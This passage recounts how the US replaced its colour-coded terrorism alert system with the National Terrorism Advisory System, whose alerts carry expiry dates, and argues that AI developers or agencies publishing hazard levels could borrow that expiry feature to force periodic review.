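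A review panel in 2009 found that the colour-coded terrorism alert system had lost the public's confidence, and the government dropped it in April 2011. Janet Napolitano, then the homeland security secretary, said that the colours had given people little practical information. The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, had just two alert levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat as far as secrecy allows, recommends what people should do, and has an expiry date.

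The new system overcorrected at first. Officials issued no alerts for more than four years, and in December 2015 they added a milder "bulletin" for general trends that did not meet the standard for an alert.

The expiry date is the part most worth copying for AI. An official who lowered the colour-coded alert level would be blamed if an attack followed, so officials were reluctant to lower it. An AI developer or agency would be just as reluctant to lower a published hazard level. If the level expires after six months, someone has to review the evidence to keep it in place.
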